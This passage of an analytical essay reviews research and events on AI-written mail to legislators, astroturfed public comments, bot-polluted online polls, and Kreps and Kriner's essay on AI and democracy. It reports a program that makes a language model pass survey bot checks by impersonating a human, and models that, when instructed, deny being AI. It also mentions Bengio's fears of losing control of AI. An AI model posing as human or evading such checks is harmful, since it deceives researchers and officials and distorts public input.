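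Campbell and Bolet wrote *Measuring MPs’ responsiveness* (2021) after a public row over their own email experiment on British MPs. They consider deception in such studies justified if the research is scientifically and socially important, other methods could not provide robust evidence, and the burden on politicians and staff is minimal.

There is a good case that the legislator experiment was important. If reading each email took a minute and each reply took five more, the experiment used about 980 hours of the offices' time, or eight minutes per legislator. That is a small burden for any one office, but the offices that took the letters most seriously bore most of it, in a year when many constituents needed help with the pandemic.

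Whether another method would have worked is more debatable. Legislators who knew which letters were tests would have read them differently, so some concealment was necessary. But Kreps and Kriner could have asked offices to agree in advance to receive test letters at some point during the year, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails. Fewer offices would have taken part, and those that did would have been more alert, but every office that answered an invented teenager would have accepted that possibility beforehand. Telling legislators afterwards was right, but it also gives them a reason to doubt the next real letter.

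### Later research on AI-written mail

In *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe a later survey, from June 2023, of how American adults react to AI-written mail. Half of the respondents had never contacted an elected representative. Some saw an email to a state legislator about education funding and were told that ChatGPT had written it, while a control group saw the same email without that information. Those told about ChatGPT were more supportive of using AI to contact politicians, but no more inclined to do so themselves.

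Schiff and Schiff warned another group that mass AI-generated messages could make politicians doubt whether a human had written to them. People in this group expected legislators to pay less attention to emails and emails to have less effect on policy, but they still supported the use of AI. The survey measured citizens' expectations and did not include legislators, but it suggests one way forged mail could discourage people from writing to legislators. The follow-up that Schiff and colleagues planned in 2025 would again vary what people read about AI in political communication, and would ask whether they feel their representatives value their messages.

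Real constituents now use these tools too, so letters no longer divide cleanly into human and AI ones, as they did in the 2020 experiment. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote their views on British political issues with help from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o. As the title indicates, such help can distort how readers see the writer and the writer's opinions, so an honest letter from a real constituent can still mislead a legislator's office.

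Some politicians already treat AI-assisted mail as a nuisance. Kevin McCabe, an elected representative who writes online, describes polished 2,500-word rebuttals that take seconds to generate and hours to answer. He looks for signs such as evenly balanced paragraphs, numbered demands, confidently cited statute numbers and a style that does not fit the sender's background. Only the last resembles the feedback legislators gave in 2020. He plans to keep answering people who write in their own words, but not to treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as constituent engagement. Like the legislators in 2020, he can describe only the letters he identified as AI-assisted. In Britain, *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) also links a surge in demands on Parliament to AI.

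No one appears to have published a repeat of the legislator experiment with a newer model. A current model would be much less likely to write letters with incoherent arguments and could add local detail on request, which should narrow the gap in reply rates between human and AI-written letters. The gap could also narrow if offices have become warier of all email and now answer fewer human letters. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to compare the new reply rates with those of 2020 and preferably include letters from real constituents.

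## The essay "How AI Threatens Democracy"

In an October 2023 essay for the Journal of Democracy, Kreps and Kriner argue that generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or video) threatens representation, accountability and trust. The essay builds on their legislator experiment but contains no other new data, and most of it is a forecast. Its warning about forged messages to officials has held up best, although nobody has proved that AI wrote the messages in the cases that came to light in 2025 and 2026. There is less evidence of harm to elections and public trust.

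### Representation

On representation, the essay argues that forged letters could mislead officials, who use letters to learn what people with strong views want. The same argument underlies the legislator experiment. Kreps and Kriner add that polls cannot fully replace letters because most citizens know little about particular policies.

Kreps and Kriner apply the same reasoning to notice and comment. Congress writes laws in broad terms and leaves agencies to settle details such as how much of a pollutant to allow. When Congress is deadlocked, presidents make more of their policy through agencies. Public comment gives unelected agency officials some democratic legitimacy, and a flood of distinct fake comments would prevent them from telling what the public thinks.

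This argument assumes that comments used to be a fair guide to public opinion, but Kreps and Kriner admit that comments always skewed towards the interests with the most at stake. Federal agencies are also supposed to weigh the facts and reasons in comments rather than how many arrive, so ten thousand fake letters with no new argument should in principle change little. The danger is greater when the decision is made by politicians who treat a large volume of mail as a sign of public opinion.

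Something close to that happened in southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, when most agenda items draw a handful of comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times report that also ran as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired the company. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, reports Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

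District staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two had sent their emails and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, the share of forged emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff had other grounds for suspicion, since several emails in different people's names came from a single CiviClick address, and one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

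The role of AI is much less clear. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it does offer clients AI tools for personalizing messages. He also said that it had approached more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, which a genuine campaign could plausibly achieve. The district never established that AI wrote the comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. State senator Christopher Cabaldon nevertheless described them as AI-generated when arguing for a bill on the subject.

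The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. But Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge if it penalized gas appliances.

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area over a rule to phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters to the air district came from a software company that uses AI, and that the Bay Area Council, a business-backed group, had paid for them. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the emails used people's names without their consent, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI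 astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which supported the clean air rules in both regions. In the spring of 2026, district staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Officials elsewhere have received seemingly fake messages against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), but it is not clear whether AI was involved.

Unlike the letters in the 2020 experiment, the messages in these campaigns carried the names of real residents. A real name gets past an office that checks addresses, but the person named can deny having sent the message. Kreps and Kriner had treated a reply as a sign that a letter passed as real, although a reply can also expose a false one. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails in favour of a gas pipeline, also sent through CiviClick, and learned that the people named had not written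 them.

The South Coast campaign looked odd because it sent 20,000 emails, even though their wording was distinct. The essay suggests that distinct wording would have hidden it. A campaign of forty emails would have been harder to notice, and no one can know how many small campaigns have succeeded.

### Are polls a safe alternative?

A legislator who no longer trusts the mail might turn to polls, which Kreps and Kriner considered mostly immune to AI-generated content, "at least for now". They were right to add that qualification, because two years later the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that takes online surveys on its own. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes the program in detail.

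The program gives a language model an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, party and state, along with a memory of its earlier answers. It pauses as if reading, moves the mouse like a human, and types answers one key at a time with occasional typos and corrections. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions that survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, Westwood's main model typed 17 every time.

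A forger needs far fewer fake poll respondents than fake letters. In a poll of 1,500 people, a 51–49 lead is 30 people, so adding 31 fake respondents who all chose the trailing candidate would reverse it, before any statistical weighting.

It is less clear whether this is already happening on a large scale. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others "overstate their case" and conflate distinct risks. Their criticism has some merit, since a person who asks ChatGPT to polish an answer still has an opinion, unlike an agent that completes the survey alone. Westwood also quotes a data company's estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, but that figure covers fraud of every kind, and people were faking survey answers for money long before language models were available.

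Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study, which concluded that chatbots were not yet infiltrating online survey data. Two of its authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and one of them also co-wrote the reply to Westwood. Their ties to Prolific are a reason for caution, though an outside researcher called the study rigorous. In September 2026, *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* reported that the estimated prevalence of survey-taking agents was still low on most platforms for paid online work, but warned that cheap, open agents would make the problem harder to control.

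Survey companies have no dependable way of filtering them out. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors could recognize answers a model had written from scratch but did little better than chance when an agent completed the survey in character. A new method raised the average score on agents from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) also found that no single method reliably removes bogus respondents, though removing them generally improves a poll.

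The risk depends heavily on how a poll finds its respondents. Anyone can volunteer for an opt-in poll, including a program posing as a hundred people. A pollster who draws a random sample of addresses decides whom to invite, so a forger cannot simply join. Some of the people invited might let AI answer for them, but *Public opinion trends in American society* treats this as a substantially smaller threat that almost disappears in face-to-face interviews. Kreps and Kriner's claim therefore still holds for random-sample polls, which are more expensive, but not for the cheap opt-in polls that a state legislator is more likely to be able to afford.

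It is also easier to fake a poll by making up the data without surveying anyone. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 that it had been fabricating data. The New York Times and other outlets had included the firm's numbers in their collections of polls. Another firm had made a similar admission in August, according to ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026).

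### Accountability

Voters can punish or reward officials only if they know roughly what those officials have done. Kreps and Kriner argue that generative AI threatens this knowledge by making propaganda harder to spot and easier to tailor. It removes the mistakes that gave away earlier propaganda, such as the missing "a" and "the" in Russian posts during the 2016 US election, and it lets propagandists write a different message for each group of voters. Enough of these messages could lead people to judge their representatives on false premises, and elections would then no longer hold officials accountable.

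The essay does not show that producing misinformation changes what voters believe. Kreps and Kriner cite research showing that AI-written propaganda is as believable as human-written propaganda, which would make propaganda cheaper to produce but not necessarily more effective. Later, in discussing trust, they write that misinformation will not necessarily change readers' minds because political views are entrenched. Both claims can be true, since a voter may be wrong about an official's record without switching sides. But if false beliefs seldom change votes, they also do less damage to accountability than the essay suggests.

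Kreps and Kriner also suggest that clumsy English may have limited the impact of Russia's 2016 campaign. But better English would not have helped if the campaign's real difficulty was that few persuadable voters saw or cared about the posts. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue more broadly in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that fears about AI and elections are exaggerated. They say that changing votes is hard and voters' attention is scarce, so a larger supply of false content does not mean that people absorb more of it. The chatbot experiments of 2025 weaken the claim that persuasion is hard, but not the point about attention, because the researchers recruited people to hold the conversations.

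False information can also reach voters when they put their own questions to AI and search services, a route that requires no targeting and that the essay does not discuss. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Innovating for the Public Good monitored how seven such services answered voters' questions about 63 competitive races, and found a fake pollster in the answers about 15 of them. People created the original deception, and the AI services repeated it.

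### Trust

Kreps and Kriner argue that misinformation can erode trust even if it persuades no one. As fake text, images and video multiply, they reason, people will no longer know what to believe and will come to distrust everything they read. Some will tune out of politics, and others will fall back on party loyalty. Trust in the media will fall further and reduce trust in government, which people need to take part in politics. Officials will also lose trust in the messages they receive, and they can respond to those messages only if they believe that constituents sent them.

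The essay offers evidence for the first and last steps of this argument, but it cites no study showing the middle step, that people who see AI-generated content then trust other sources less. Kreps's news-story experiments showed that readers found machine-written text plausible. Long-running surveys show that Americans' trust in government has fallen over half a century, and research from the 1990s links trust in government to trust in the media. But that decline began decades before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of ChatGPT's effect on trust.

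Such studies exist, and they support part of the prediction. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a fake political video left viewers uncertain more often than it deceived them, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), by Filipe Campante and colleagues, describes a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Readers who had just seen how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones trusted all news less, including the paper's own. But they then visited its website more often, and fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions. They looked for a source they could rely on, which is nearly the opposite of the nihilism Kreps and Kriner feared. People who don't already read a respected newspaper may react differently.

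The South Coast case fits the essay's argument about officials' trust. The agency could not tell which of the 20,000 emails it received were genuine, and it is now considering a system that would require proof that a human sent each comment. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible and that the safeguards against them will discourage people from taking part. If Plummer is right, honest residents will have to make more effort to comment even when the agency catches the forgeries.

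### The remedies

The first of Kreps and Kriner's four suggested remedies is software that detects AI-written text, which they expected to be only a partial solution. The software is unreliable, and an agency needs to know whether the named person meant to send the message, which even accurate detection would not establish. A resident may sincerely send a letter that ChatGPT drafted, and a forger can put human-written text under a stranger's name.

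California has tried to draw this distinction in law. The governor signed Cabaldon's bill on 30 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they send no more than a person ordinarily would. Agencies may check for AI with detection tools that a separate law requires large AI companies to provide. Those tools cover audio, images and video, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), so they will not help with emails. The ban also applies only if AI was used, and CiviClick denies that AI was used in the case Cabaldon gave as a reason for the bill.

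The essay also looks to AI companies, which had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration a few months earlier. Such safeguards are limited here because a request for a persuasive letter to a legislator is legitimate and looks the same whether it comes from a constituent or a forger. Instructions can also override a model's tendency to disclose that it is an AI. When Westwood asked nine other models the question about 17 and pi, seven answered as humans.

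On digital literacy, Kreps and Kriner hoped that readers could learn to recognize ChatGPT's bland, formulaic style, much as some legislators said they knew how their constituents wrote. This method has become less reliable, since Westwood's program matched its writing to the education of the person it was imitating. They also advised checking surprising claims against several sources, which is still sound because it does not depend on style. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), David Altman, a political scientist who studies direct democracy, argues that institutions should do most of the verifying because busy citizens cannot.

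Finally, legislators could use AI themselves to spot inauthentic messages and sort constituents' concerns. California already uses it to sift public comments on how AI affects jobs. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch studied a related use, drafting replies to constituents, in *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* (2023). They found that people may receive AI-drafted replies favourably if a human oversees them, but that poor replies could damage their confidence in the legislator.

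### Reception and the disagreement with Bengio

The essay was one of six in a symposium on AI, which the Journal of Democracy's *Will AI End Democracy?* (2023) introduces. Other contributors wrote about AI in autocracies, job losses and the redesign of democratic institutions. Scholars have since cited the essay as a general reference on AI's dangers to politics, sometimes for stronger claims than it supports. Altman cites it three times, once for the claim that personalized persuasion threatens shared public debate. Kreps and Kriner wrote only that microtargeting "could" transform disinformation, and the large British experiments later found that tailoring a message added very little.

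After the many national elections of 2024, the same journal published *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025), which argues that attention should now move from elections to slower risks. Jackson and Woolley expect that efforts to replace political communication with AI will weaken representation, that wealth and power will become more concentrated, and that reliable sources of information will keep losing money. Two of these concerns overlap with Kreps and Kriner's points about representation and trust. But Kreps and Kriner want officials to keep working closely with AI companies, while Jackson and Woolley want policymakers to rely less on the industry's views.

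Within the 2023 symposium itself, Kreps and Kriner's views differed more sharply from those of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI. They open their essay by dismissing the idea that generative AI threatens human existence as "neither plausibly imminent, nor necessarily plausible". Bengio argued that AI with superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years, that nobody could guarantee control over it, and that governments had to act at once.

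Kreps and Kriner defend their view briefly, pointing out that Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine told to make paperclips destroys everything in its way, is not about to come true, while the harm to democracy is immediate. But Bostrom's story only illustrates a broader worry, that people may build systems more capable than themselves without being able to control what those systems pursue. Bengio's argument rests on that worry and does not depend on Bostrom's scenario. The two sides were also partly discussing different systems, since Kreps and Kriner had in mind the text generators of 2023 and Bengio the systems that might follow them. Experts were still divided in late 2026, and some prominent researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, shared Bengio's fear that people could lose control of such systems.
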